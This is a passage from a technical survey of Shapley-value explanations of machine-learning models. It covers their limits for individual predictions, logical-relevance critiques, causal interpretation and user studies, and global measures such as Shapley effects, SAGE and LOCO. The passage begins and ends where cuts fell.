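$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the contributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem has four conditions:

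- The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output.
- If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its own function were explained alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the reference population includes nearby values outside the small interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour everywhere else.

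Marginal Shapley contributions and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions. Conditional contributions can violate the second condition when features are correlated, because a feature then gets credit for the information it carries about the others. Neural networks of moderate size meet the fourth condition, but linear models do not.

Two one-feature models show why the theorem holds. Let $x$ be uniform between $-1$ and 1, and compare $x - 3x^2$ with $-x - 3x^2$ at $x = 0$. Both models output 0 there and $-1$ on average, so the feature's contribution is 1 in both. Near 0, however, the first model's output rises with $x$ and the second's falls. The general proof allows any behaviour inside the small interval and adjusts the function outside it until the average gives the desired contribution, so two models with opposite local behaviour can always have the same contribution.

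This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often contributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the contribution and the slope have opposite signs in a simple family of models, $ax^k - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, under a condition on the reference population, the signs differ for between 25% and 50% of the models. For instance, if $k = 2$ and the reference population averages are 0 for $x$ and $3/4$ for $x^2$, the contribution is $a/4 - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between $1/2$ and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

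They also tested trained neural networks on five tabular and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten networks and explained 20 instances. They moved single features up and down by up to 10% of their range to see which direction raised the output and whether the output varied unusually much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods based on the model's slope did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on images.

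The test of direction used a needlessly weak rule for interpreting SHAP values. It took a large positive contribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, which is wrong even for a linear model when the feature's value is below average. The poor results show that this common reading is unreliable, but a rule that also accounted for the average might have done better. The theorem covers every rule, so it doesn't have this limitation.

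Their remedy is to ask the model directly. Suppose that the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and that a user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in an interval of length $\delta$. A test that evaluates the model at $m$ random points never gives a false alarm, and it detects the change with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^m.$$

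With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations give a probability of 92%. The number of evaluations needed rises quickly if several features may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark. A loan applicant can find out what a particular rise in income would do with only one evaluation, by entering the new income and leaving everything else unchanged.

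### Necessary and sufficient values

A feature's contribution also isn't enough to determine whether the prediction depended on that feature. A feature value is sufficient for a prediction if it guarantees that prediction whatever the other values are, and necessary if changing it, with the other values fixed, could change the prediction. In the small logical examples, with 0 and 1 equally likely, contributions are only loosely related to either property.

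| Instance | Contribution of the first value | Sufficient | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OR 1 | 1/8 | Yes | No |
| 1 AND 1 | 3/8 | No | Yes |
| 1 OR 0 | 3/8 | Yes | Yes |

The last two contributions are identical, although only one of the values would be enough by itself. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) helps explain why. In the marginal game, each term in the Shapley formula measures how sufficient the feature is relative to one subset of the other features. The Shapley value averages these terms, so it combines many measures of sufficiency into one number.

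Kumar and colleagues object that people do not give all causes equal attention. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, which every long-winged beetle needs, over a mutation that the other could replace. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with dividing the outcome among all three.

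The conflict is milder in the Shapley values. If a beetle has both mutations and the baseline has neither mutation nor the right temperature, the temperature gets $2/3$ and each mutation gets $1/6$, so the necessary cause gets four times as much credit as either mutation. But a reader who saw only these values could not tell that the temperature was necessary and that neither individual mutation was.

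### Features that are logically irrelevant

The most persistent critics of Shapley explanations base their argument on logic. They define an abductive explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and has no smaller subset that does so. It can be written as an IF-THEN rule. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

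Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that contributions should respect this distinction, and they found classifiers for which they do not. One of their models has three features, each 0 or 1. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is $x_2$, and otherwise it is $x_3$. For the instance $(1, 0, 1)$ the output is 0, and the only abductive explanation is

$$\text{IF } x_1 = 1 \text{ and } x_2 = 0 \text{ THEN } f(x) = 0.$$

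The third feature is irrelevant to this prediction because the model never uses it when $x_1 = 1$. If all eight inputs are equally likely, however, the contributions of the three features are $-1/4$, $-3/8$ and $+1/8$. The third is positive because $x_3 = 1$ raises the expected output when $x_1$ is unknown. This is not an effect of correlation, since the features are independent and the marginal and conditional games therefore agree.

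A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model that outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs $3/2$ if $x_2 = 1$ and $-1/2$ if $x_2 = 0$. For the instance $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ alone determines the prediction, yet its Shapley value is zero.

| Known features | Expected output |
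|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| $x_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output by $1/4$, and learning $x_1$ second lowers the expected output by $1/4$, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero. The irrelevant feature $x_2$ is credited with the whole $1/4$ difference between the prediction and the average output. Some continuous models show the same pattern, so the problem is not limited to features with a few discrete values.

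Another example in the same paper is less convincing because it averages the class labels 0, 1, 4 and 7 as if they were quantities, which gives the deciding feature a contribution of zero. Explaining the output for class 1 alone, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko would, gives that feature the entire contribution. The same change does not fix the explanation of the three-feature model above, because that model's output is already 0 or 1.

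### The dispute over relevance

One reply is that logical relevance and Shapley contributions measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this objection. It points to features that are crucial to a prediction but still get a contribution of 0, and to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's guarantee that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

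The counterexamples break that promise under only one of two meanings of "influence". If a feature has influence when it changes the expected output for at least one coalition, the promise is just the dummy axiom, and $x_3$ in the three-feature model does have influence. If a feature has influence only when changing it could change this prediction while the other values stay as they are, the counterexamples show that the promise is false. Most users probably have this second meaning in mind.

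The critics have changed their view of what causes the problem. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept fundamentally flawed and suggested that the average includes sets of features that should not count. A year later, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributed the problem solely to the value function and kept the Shapley value.

The corrected scores use a different game, in which a coalition is worth 1 if the values of its features guarantee the prediction, or keep the output within a chosen tolerance, and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always get zero, and relevant ones always get a positive score. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) had ruled out the Shapley value as a summary of abductive explanations because its formula needs sets other than the minimal ones. The corrected game avoids this problem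 by giving every set a value.

The table compares the two kinds of score for several of the examples, with a small tolerance for the product.

| Instance | Ordinary contributions | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three-feature model at (1, 0, 1) | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Two-feature model at (1, 1) | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 |
| 1 OR 1 | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1 AND 1 | 3/8, 3/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $x_1 x_2$ at (10, 0.1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

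The corrected scores fix the first two rows, but they don't separate the OR case from the AND case, and they are no better than ordinary contributions at showing that the product is more sensitive to $x_2$. Unlike ordinary contributions, they have no sign, and they always add up to 1, so they don't show how far the prediction is from the average. Sufficiency is also all or nothing, so a single exceptional input can stop a coalition from counting as sufficient.

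*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) makes a simpler proposal, which drops the Shapley value and scores a feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. In the three-feature example, this gives scores of 1, 1 and 0. For one prediction in that paper, both LIME and SHAP gave a non-zero score to a person's family relationship, which was irrelevant, and overlooked education, which was the most important feature by the new measure.

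Létoffé and colleagues compared their corrected scores with SHAP on ten tabular data sets and on images of handwritten digits. They measured how well the two rankings agreed on the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average agreement was 0.84 on one small data set, below 0.5 on most of the others, and 0 on the digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is fair for the larger data sets but too strong for the small ones. The comparison shows that the two scores differ in practice, but not which is more useful.

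For complex models, the software cannot check every possible input, so it calls a coalition sufficient if no input in a sample contradicts it. If the sample is the training data and no row shares the applicant's exact income, then income alone passes this test because no row can contradict it. Rare values cause the same problem for conditional expectations.

Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. That is reasonable for studies that took a zero contribution to mean that a feature was irrelevant, or a large one to mean that the prediction depended on it. It is less reasonable for a study that only needed to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features.

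### Causes in the world

A model can predict well from features that do not cause the outcome. In the hypothetical case of the health worker, the positive swab contributed by far the most to the estimated probability of COVID-19, but swabs do not cause infections. Entering a different swab result would change the estimate but not the patient's condition.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the familiar example of ice cream sales and drownings. Both are high in hot weather, so a model may predict more drownings when someone enters higher sales. They then work out when changing an input does point to a real cause. Their measure is the average change in the output when a yes-or-no feature switches from 0 to 1 and the other features keep their values. They prove that it is non-zero for the direct causes of the outcome,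 and only for those, under these conditions:

- The model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data exactly.
- The dependencies in the data match the causal structure that generated them.
- The data include every relevant variable.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.

The swab fails the last condition because a positive result is an effect of the infection. Ice cream sales fail the third condition if the data don't include the weather. If the data do include the weather and the other conditions hold, changing the sales no longer changes the prediction.

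Most real datasets leave some causes unobserved. The measure can still pick up a stand-in for an unobserved cause, meaning an observed feature that influences the cause or is influenced by it. It may also pick up features that are neither causes nor stand-ins. Cheng and colleagues rule out a causal reading if an unobserved direct cause has no stand-in.

A feature's contribution is a less direct guide to causes than the effect of changing that input. A genuine cause can have a contribution of zero because its value happens to be average, and in the conditional game, a feature that the model ignores can get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation when the stakes are high. They note that the assumptions about the data that would justify a causal reading are rarely stated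 and hold even less often.

### Similar cases

Marginal contributions carry over to similar cases if the model is additive, but not in general if features interact. In the model $x_1 x_2$, the value $x_1 = 10$ contributes $5x_2$. Changing $x_2$ from 0.1 to $-0.1$ therefore changes the contribution from 0.5 to $-0.5$, and at $x_2 = 10$ it is 50.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko suggested averaging a feature value's contributions over all the instances that have it, and plotting the average for each value. For $x_1 = 10$ the average is zero, because $x_2$ averages zero, although the value matters in nearly every case. Their plots also show how widely the underlying differences vary. When the spread is wide, the average is not a reliable guide to an individual instance.

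Abductive explanations are better suited to this purpose. For example, the three-feature model outputs 0 for every input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. But such a rule for a complex model may need to fix so many values that it covers hardly anyone except the person it was written for.

### What people do with contributions

People may still learn something useful from contributions, even if the strict inferences fail. In 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko reported a controlled experiment with 122 students, who predicted a model's outputs better with the contributions than without them. But the students always received the explanations in the second round, after practising without them, so some or all of the improvement may have come from practice.

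Lundberg and Lee asked a different question in their two user studies, namely whether people who understand a model would divide its output as Shapley values do. In one of them, 30 people considered a sickness score based on two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 5 if a patient has exactly one symptom, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the first symptom to become known adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each symptom has a Shapley value of

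$$\frac{5 + (2 - 5)}{2} = 1.$$

The most common answer was also 1 point for each symptom. In the other study, 52 people divided the three men's earnings, and the most common answer again matched the Shapley values. The earnings study is more informative because the two symptoms are interchangeable, so anyone who splits the 2 points equally will arrive at 1 each.

The participants knew the whole game before they divided the total, but a user of SHAP sees only the shares. The score would rise from 2 to 5 if the fever went away, but someone who saw only that fever and cough contribute 1 each might expect it to fall to 1.

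Studies of people at work suggest that such misunderstandings are common. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used interpretability tools, including the SHAP library, through observation and a survey. According to Kumar and colleagues' summary, many participants did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents, but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment and trusted it too much.

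During fieldwork with a company's data science team in 2018, Samir Passi and Steven Jackson saw managers judge a model useful entirely on the basis of its list of important features, because some of the highly weighted ones matched their business intuitions. When other features did not match, a data scientist reminded the managers that models use "a lot of complex math" and may reveal things people do not know. No list could have counted against the model, because matches were taken as support and mismatches could be explained as discoveries. The fieldwork concerned feature importance in general, but people may treat plausible Shapley contributions the same way. A developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations mislead, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the model is acceptable.

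In 2019, Hilde Weerts and colleagues gave people SHAP explanations, asked them to assess whether individual predictions were correct, and found no evidence that the explanations helped. This is unsurprising, since the method doesn't use the correct answer.

More transparency can even make errors harder to spot. In a 2018 experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a clear model with few features were better at simulating its predictions, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The experiment tested simple models, not Shapley explanations, but it shows that predicting what a model will do and judging whether it is right are separate skills, and the students in the 2014 experiment were tested only on predicting.

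Kumar and colleagues prefer that analysts start with a specific question, such as whether a feature was processed incorrectly, whether the model relies on a spurious correlation, or whether accuracy would improve without a particular input. Analysts can use the contributions to decide where to look, then answer the question by checking the data, changing an input or retraining the model.

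## Importance measures defined for a whole data set

An explanation of one prediction cannot show whether a model would be less accurate without a feature, because accuracy is measured over many predictions. People who ask how important income is across all applicants may want to know whether the model uses income at all, how much of the variation in its output comes from income, or how much income improves its accuracy.

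The answers can differ even without interactions. Suppose three independent features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is $2x_1 + 3x_3$ plus random noise. A badly trained model predicts $2x_1 + x_2$. Its coefficient for $x_1$ is correct, but it includes an effect of $x_2$ that comes only from noise, and it omits $x_3$.

| Question | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
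| Does the model use the feature? | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing to divide |
| How much of the output's variance comes from it? | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| How much does it reduce this model's squared error? | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| How much could it reduce the best possible model's squared error? | 4 | 0 | 9 | 13 |

The second feature produces a fifth of the output's variance but makes the predictions worse. The third is of no use to this model but would be the most useful feature in a better one. Each numerical row divides a different total, and no sharing rule would make the rows agree. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) count the freedom to choose the value function as an advantage of Shapley values, but note that it has also led to many different definitions of importance.

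### Dividing R squared in a regression

Statisticians were dividing the $R^2$ of a linear regression among its predictors long before anyone explained single predictions with Shapley values. $R^2$ is a global measure, the fraction of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. The amount a predictor adds to $R^2$ depends on which others are already in the regression, unless the predictors are uncorrelated.

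Suppose predictor A alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.40, predictor B alone gives 0.30, and both together give 0.50. A adds 0.40 if it enters the model first and 0.20 if it enters second. B adds 0.30 if it enters first and 0.10 if it enters second. Crediting each predictor with the $R^2$ it gives alone counts the overlap of 0.20 twice, while crediting each with what it adds when it enters second omits the overlap.

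In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging over all orders of entry, which gives 0.30 and 0.20. In *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) point out that this average is the Shapley value of the game in which $v(S)$ is the $R^2$ of a regression on the predictors in $S$. Chevan and Sutherland divided $R^2$ in the same way in 1991 without recognising the Shapley value, and Stufken pointed out the connection a year later.

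Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, used the Shapley value because apparently useful variables can get a negative share of $R^2$ when predictors are correlated. One older rule multiplies each predictor's standardised coefficient by its correlation with the outcome, and these products add up to $R^2$. For example, if two predictors have correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 with the outcome and 0.8 with each other, their standardised coefficients are 1 and −0.5. The rule then gives them shares of 0.60 and −0.15, which add up to an $R^2$ of 0.45. The Shapley shares are 0.36 and 0.09. Shapley shares can never be negative here, because adding a predictor to a least-squares regression never lowers $R^2$ on the data used to fit it.

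Lundberg and Lee trace one of the six methods that SHAP unifies to this paper, and they present all six as explanations of single predictions. But $R^2$ is computed over a whole data set, so dividing it among the features does not explain any single prediction. To explain one, the $R^2$ of each retrained regression has to be replaced with that regression's prediction for one instance. The retraining and the Shapley weights stay the same, but the total to be divided changes from the explained variance to the difference between one prediction and the average.

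### Dividing the variance of the output

Engineers face a similar problem with computer simulations. They may be unsure of a river's flow rate and the height of its banks, and want to know which uncertainty matters most for the simulated water level. They have a model $f$ but no table of correct answers, so the natural total to divide among the features is the variance of the model's output. In 2014, the statistician Art Owen proposed using the Shapley value to divide it when the features are independent. Song, Nelson and Staum studied the resulting measures in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016), and Owen argued for using them when features depend on each other in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016).

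The value function is

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[f(X) \mid X_S]\big).$$

If we know only the features in $S$, our best guess at the output is the conditional expectation, and $v(S)$ is the variance of that guess across the population. The guess is always the null prediction when no features are known, so $v(\emptyset) = 0$, and it equals the output when all of them are known, so $v(N) = \mathrm{Var}(f(X))$. The Shapley values of this game are the Shapley effects, which analysts usually divide by $\mathrm{Var}(f(X))$ so that they sum to 1.

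For independent features, the effects have a simple form. We can write any model with finite variance as a constant plus one piece for every non-empty set of features:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{W \neq \emptyset} f_W(x_W).$$

Each piece depends only on the features in $W$, and averages to zero over any one of them when the others are fixed. The pieces are therefore uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Averaging over the features outside $S$ also removes every piece that involves any of them, which leaves

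$$v(S) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq W \subseteq S} \sigma_W^2, \qquad \sigma_W^2 = \mathrm{Var}(f_W(X_W)).$$

The prediction difference $\Delta(S)$ had the same form, as a sum of interactions over the subsets of $S$, and the Shapley value split each interaction equally among its members. The same argument now gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{W \ni i} \frac{\sigma_W^2}{|W|}.$$

A feature's Shapley effect includes all the variance that the feature produces alone, half the variance from each interaction with one other feature, a third from each interaction with two others, and so on. The linear model $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, has no interactions, and the Shapley effects are 31% and 69% of the variance. For the instance $(\tfrac12, \tfrac13)$, the two features' contributions were equal in size.

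Older measures treat interactions differently. The first-order Sobol' index of a feature is the share of variance it explains alone, and the total index is the share that remains, on average, when all the other features are known. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo, 2020) uses a standard test function, $\sin(x_1)(1 + x_3^4/10) + 7\sin^2(x_2)$, with independent features uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$.

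| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.314 | 0.442 | 0 | 0.756 |
| Shapley effect | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.122 | 1 |
| Total index | 0.558 | 0.442 | 0.244 | 1.244 |

The interaction between the first and third features produces 24.4% of the variance. The first-order indices omit it, and the total indices count it twice, once for each feature. The Shapley effects split it between the two features, so they do not measure how much learning one feature alone would improve the guess. Learning $x_3$ alone would not improve it at all, although its Shapley effect is 12%.

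Plischke and colleagues also prove that, for independent features, a Shapley effect lies between the first-order index and the midpoint of the first-order and total indices. It reaches the midpoint only if the feature takes part in no interaction of more than two features. So there is little reason to compute the Shapley effect when the two indices nearly agree. When they don't, Plischke and colleagues compute it from the $2^n$ coalition values instead of all the orderings, which makes about 20 features manageable if the model runs almost instantly.

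Safety engineers often care more about whether a water level passes a dangerous threshold than about ordinary variation below it. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore replace the output with 1 if it exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and divide the variance of that variable among the features. They applied the method to a river flood model and a model of the COVID-19 epidemic. Failures are usually rare, so random sampling would need very many simulations. In *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) estimate the effects from a single sample of failures, for models with more than about ten features.

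### When features depend on each other

The split into uncorrelated pieces no longer works when features are dependent. Some earlier methods kept a version of it by adding covariance terms, but these can make a feature's importance negative. The value function of the Shapley effects needs no such split. Knowing more features never reduces the variance of the best guess, so no increment, and therefore no Shapley effect, can be negative.

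The price is familiar from the conditional game for single predictions, which can credit a feature that the model ignores. Take the model $f = x_1$, where both features are normal with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Knowing $x_1$ explains all the variance, and knowing only $x_2$ explains $\rho^2$ of it. The second feature therefore adds $\rho^2$ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second:

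$$\phi_1 = 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{\rho^2}{2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the unused feature gets 40% of the variance. Some researchers call this "Shapley's joke".

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) shows that the bounds from the Sobol' indices also fail. In the example, $x_2$ has a first-order index of $\rho^2$ and a total index of zero, so the supposed lower bound is above the supposed upper bound. This happens because the first-order index includes what $x_2$ reveals about $x_1$, while the total index includes only what $x_2$ adds when $x_1$ is known.

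Whether the credit for $x_2$ is an error depends on the purpose of the analysis. Knowing that $x_2$ is a good substitute for $x_1$ may help someone decide which quantity to measure. But someone who wants to simplify the simulation needs to know that the model ignores $x_2$, and cannot learn this from its Shapley effect.

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, designed a different division for the second purpose. It starts from the variance that would remain unexplained without the features in $S$:

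$$w(S) = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{\bar S})\big] = v(N) - v(N \setminus S).$$

For the Shapley value, switching from $v$ to $w$ changes nothing. A feature's increment to $w$ in any order equals its increment to $v$ in the reverse order, and the Shapley value gives both orders the same weight. Proportional marginal effects instead weight each order by the inverse of the product of the values $w$ of all the coalitions formed along the way. Orders that begin with features of little unique value get more weight, so those features more often receive only the small increment of an early arrival. With two features, the result is simply

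$$\mathrm{PME}_i = w(N)\,\frac{w(\{i\})}{w(\{1\}) + w(\{2\})}.$$

For $f = x_1$, we have $w(\{1\}) = 1 - \rho^2$ and $w(\{2\}) = 0$, so the first feature gets everything.

The method also changes the shares of features that the model does use. In the model $x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$, let all three features be normal with variance 1, and let $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.9. The formulas of Herin and colleagues give these shares of the variance:

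| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley effect | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

The Shapley effects of the two correlated features are fairly close because each feature contains most of the same information as the other. The proportional shares of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are in the ratio 9 to 1, which is the ratio of their squared coefficients.

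Herin and colleagues prove that unused features get a proportional effect of zero and the others get a positive one, provided that no feature is an exact function of the rest. But if $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, leaving out either one loses no information, so $w$ is the same for both and each gets half of the variance, even if the model uses only one of them. Herin and colleagues recommend using proportional effects together with Shapley effects. A feature with a large Shapley effect and a proportional effect of zero matters only through its relationship with other features.

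### Dividing the model's accuracy

A model's output can vary a great deal for reasons that have nothing to do with the outcome, as with $x_2$ in the badly trained model. Covert and colleagues therefore divide predictive power. Their method is SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance. It requires the correct outcome $Y$ for each case and a loss function $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is. A coalition's value is the reduction in expected loss that its features bring compared with the null prediction:

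$$v(S) = E\big[\ell(\phi_0, Y)\big] - E\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big], \qquad f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The SAGE values are the Shapley values of this game. They add up to the model's total improvement over the null prediction, and a negative value means the feature tends to make the predictions worse. They do not depend on a feature's scale, so a gene's activity gets the same SAGE value whether the model receives it as a count or as the count's logarithm.

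If the loss is squared error and the model is the best possible one, $f(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, then $v(S)$ equals $\mathrm{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_S])$ and the SAGE values are the Shapley effects before division by the total variance. For classifiers there is a similar link to information theory. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. For a classifier that outputs the true class probabilities,

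$$v(S) = I(Y; X_S), \qquad v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = I(Y; X_i \mid X_S).$$

The mutual information $I(Y; X_S)$ measures how much knowing the features in $S$ reduces uncertainty about the class. The second expression is the further reduction from learning feature $i$, and it is never negative.

Two small cases show how SAGE differs from methods that test one feature at a time. In the first, the features are two fair coin flips, and the class is 1 if exactly one lands heads. In the second, the class is the result of a single flip, and both features equal that result. The table gives the information from each feature in bits.

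| Case | Each feature alone | Loss from removing each feature | SAGE values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one head | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| One flip and its copy | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Testing each feature alone misses interactions, and removing features one at a time misses a useful feature if another feature duplicates it. SAGE detects both interactions and duplicated features, but it can give the same values in either case. Monteiro and colleagues likewise object that Shapley effects cannot distinguish interaction from dependence between features.

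### From single cases to a SAGE value

SAGE has an exact link to Shapley values for single cases. For one case $(x, y)$, consider the game

$$v_{x,y}(S) = \ell(\phi_0, y) - \ell(f_S(x_S), y).$$

The value function of SAGE is the population average of the single-case value function for the loss. Shapley values are additive across value functions, so a feature's SAGE value is the average of its Shapley values for single cases. These single-case values are shares of the loss, whereas the widely used mean absolute SHAP value is based on shares of the prediction.

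Covert and colleagues avoid computing and then averaging a local explanation for every case, which would be wasteful. They draw one case and one ordering of the features at a time, reveal the features in that order, and credit each feature with the drop in loss when it is revealed. The errors for individual cases are large but average out. The procedure stops by the same kind of rule as the R function *permshap*. In their comparison, averaging separate local explanations took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations, a factor roughly equal to the number of cases. They acknowledge that less precise local explanations would have narrowed the gap, though such explanations would be of little use for explaining single cases.

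The software uses marginal expectations, as SHAP often does, so it does not estimate exactly the quantity in the definition. Exact copies of a feature can then get different values, and the link with mutual information no longer holds. All the published experiments used this version.

### How well SAGE predicts accuracy

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five data sets with 12 to 784 features, using models that included boosted trees, logistic regression and a neural network. For each data set, they drew thousands of random subsets of features, retrained a model on each subset, and checked how closely the model's performance matched the sum of its features' importance scores. They compared SAGE with other methods, including permutation tests, which shuffle one feature's values among the cases and record the loss of accuracy, models trained on one feature each, and models retrained without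 one feature.

| Method | Bank marketing | Bike rentals | Credit quality | Breast cancer | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |
| Permutation test | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| One feature alone | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| One feature removed | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |

SAGE had the highest correlation on three data sets. It was behind the permutation test on credit quality (0.9565 against 0.9571) and behind the single-feature models on breast cancer. Removing one feature at a time failed badly on the data sets with more features, where other features can often replace the missing one. The permutation test is much simpler than SAGE, and its correlation was within 0.003 of SAGE's on every data set, so these results are weak evidence for preferring SAGE.

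The test also compares two different quantities. SAGE measures what the existing model gets from its features, and retraining measures what a new model could get from them. The third and fourth rows of the table show these quantities for the badly trained model at the start, and they differ for two of the three features. They should be closer for a model that fits well.

Other experiments showed clearer differences between the methods. When Covert and colleagues retrained digit classifiers on only the highest-ranked pixels, the pixels chosen by SAGE gave the best accuracy, but single-feature models were better at finding pixels that could be discarded. SAGE also helped find faulty data. In the bank marketing set, shifting the recorded month by one made the model less accurate and sharply lowered the month's SAGE value, which pointed to the faulty feature.

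### Choosing which features to keep

People often use importance scores to decide which features to drop. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) argues, using small invented games, that Shapley's axioms can work against this use. The coin flips suggest why, since both features have a SAGE value of half a bit in each case, but dropping one is safe only when the other is a copy of it.

Ranking features by Shapley value can also lead to a poor selection. Suppose two features are exact copies, and including one or both improves accuracy by 10 points. A third feature always adds 4 points. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. An analyst who keeps the top two features keeps both copies and gains 10 points, although one copy and the third feature would have gained 14. If the third feature adds 6 points instead, it has the highest Shapley value. An analyst who keeps only that feature gains 6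 points, although either copy would have gained 10.

Estimating the Shapley values more accurately would not help. Symmetry requires equal shares for the copies, and efficiency requires that the shares add up to what all three features achieve together. Shapley values divide credit among the full set of features, so they do not necessarily identify the best smaller set.

Another objection, raised in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), is that Shapley values can give irrelevant features non-zero importance, which makes them less useful for selecting features and so for scientific discovery. The objection applies to games based on conditional expectations or retraining. The digit experiment suggests that a Shapley ranking can still be a useful starting point, but an analyst who wants a small, accurate model has to train candidate models and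 compare them.

### Leaving out one feature

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, conclude that Shapley values offer little that a simpler measure does not. That measure is LOCO, short for "leave out covariates". Let $\mu(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$ be the best prediction from all the features, and $\mu_{-j}$ the best prediction without feature $j$. LOCO is the increase in expected squared error when the feature is left out:

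$$\psi_j = E\big[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\big] - E\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2\big] = E\big[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\big].$$

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance, the accuracy lost when a model is refitted without a feature, requires only one extra model per feature. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of LOCO scores over all the smaller models that use subsets of the other features, because each increment is the gain from adding feature $j$ to one of them. Verdinelli and Wasserman question why these smaller models matter, since most of them predict badly, and ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. It is the average gain in accuracy over all orders of adding the features, whereas LOCO describes the effect of removing one feature from the full model, a change that someone might actually make.

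The two measures are compared by how much importance they give the first feature in a linear outcome with $d$ features. The table uses ten features, each with variance 1, and every nonzero coefficient equals 1.

| Which features affect the outcome | Relation among the features | LOCO of $x_1$ | Shapley value of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $x_1$ | Independent | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_1$ | All identical | 0 | 0.1 |
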